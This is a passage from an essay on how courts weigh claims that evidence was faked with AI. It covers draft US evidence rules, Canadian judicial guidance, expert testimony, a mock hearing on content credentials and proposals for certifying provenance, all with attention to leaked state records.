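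Canadian judges have received similar advice. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council's guidance tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it either. It cites an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

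Syria's replies to the Caesar photographs would probably have failed such a test, because they identified no altered picture. But a challenger can have plausible grounds to dispute a genuine record. Although the Homeland Security memo about iPhones was real, the circulating copy carried an OpenAI watermark, which a judge might well have considered enough to open an inquiry under the draft Rule 901(c).

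The party offering the memo would then have needed stronger proof than usual. According to the committee's draft note on the rule, testimony from a witness with knowledge, which is normally enough, would not ordinarily meet the higher standard. The agency had confirmed the memo, but a leaker who is the only witness against a hostile government would be in a much worse position. The court might want a second witness or the original file, and either could expose more people. Judges can often hide a witness's name from the public, but the defence normally needs to know whom it is questioning. If the defendant is a former security official, the name may reach the official's old colleagues.

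The rule could also be hard on defendants. In a case like the one in Texas, an innocent person might have no evidence of fabrication except their own word that the event never happened. The evidence they need could be in the original file, which the prosecution or its informant holds. A fair version of the rule would let the defence examine that file before having to give its reasons, and would provide funding for an expert if the defendant couldn't afford one.

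The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI. If a party suspected that someone had typed a false order in a word processor, the ordinary, lower standard would apply. An earlier version, which the committee discussed in November 2024, covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The broader wording suits leaks better, because an examiner often can't tell which tool a forger used, and a false date does the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it.

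### Requiring an expert

Rule 707 could help people who rely on genuine leaks by making it harder to use detector scores against them. A lawyer could not simply show jurors a screenshot of a "98% AI" score if a human expert would have to justify the same opinion. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and few detectors have good test results for scanned police files.

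Rule 707 applies to evidence presented at trial, but judges generally don't have to follow the rules of evidence when they decide whether to admit an item. A weak detector score might therefore be enough to trigger the stricter standard in Rule 901(c), even if jurors could never see the score.

Requiring an expert for every leaked document would do more harm. It would add cost and delay to cases that a register or a former clerk could settle. An expert may also want the original phone or memory stick, which a source may have destroyed for safety. In Koblenz the state, not the victims, paid for Rothschild's analysis, but people bringing private claims rarely have that help. For the ICC, Vazquez Llorente suggests borrowing specialists from governments and companies. That would ease the shortage of experts, although a defendant could reasonably object to one from a government that opposed their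 own in a war.

Opposing lawyers also have to understand the expert well enough to find the weak points. The TRUE project at Swansea University, which studies trust in user-generated evidence such as witnesses' phone videos, helped test this in a mock hearing in London in July 2025. Six barristers, three on each side, questioned an expert from Starling Lab for four hours about an invented case based on a real airstrike in Yemen. The defendant, a pilot, admitted to one strike on a military target at 9:00. The prosecution said he had returned at about 10:30 and killed at least six civilians who were helping the injured.

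The evidence included a video with two sets of content credentials. A Sony camera produced the first set, and a group of investigators later added the second to state that they had verified the video. The expert report deliberately omitted a detailed check of the investigators' certificate, to give the defence something to find. The barristers spent much of the time on how people can remove credentials and how hard it is to get a certificate, and did not get to the omission.

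The barristers had no experience of digital investigation, and the expert later thought the exercise had been too clever for a training day. One hearing can't show how often real courts miss such flaws, but it suggests that an expert for one side is not much protection if the other side has none.

Yvonne McDermott Rees of the TRUE project takes a similar view to Pfefferkorn's on how new the problem is. In the podcast *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI? (2026)*, she accepts that visual evidence is becoming more complex for judges but says that "manipulation has always been around".

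### Requiring provenance data

A rule that required content credentials would exclude almost every leaked state record, including the Caesar photographs. Like WITNESS, Pfefferkorn worries that courts may disbelieve people who can't afford cameras that sign their pictures. Even without such a rule, lawyers could encourage jurors to distrust any picture that lacks credentials.

Credentials can help a defendant, for example by showing that a police video is an edited copy of a longer recording. Under a fairer rule, the police and other well-equipped institutions would therefore be asked to preserve provenance data when they have it, but its absence would not count against a witness who never had any.

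Hopkins and Carvalho suggest a cheaper alternative for civil cases if forged documents become a serious problem. Parties and their lawyers would have to certify whether AI had created or edited any document they disclosed, and a false answer could put them in contempt of court. This would make lawyers ask useful questions. But someone relying on a leak may not know what happened to a file before it reached them, as the sharpened copy of the iPhone memo showed. They should be allowed to answer "unknown", with an account of whom they asked, because a rule that accepted only yes or no would push honest people to guess.
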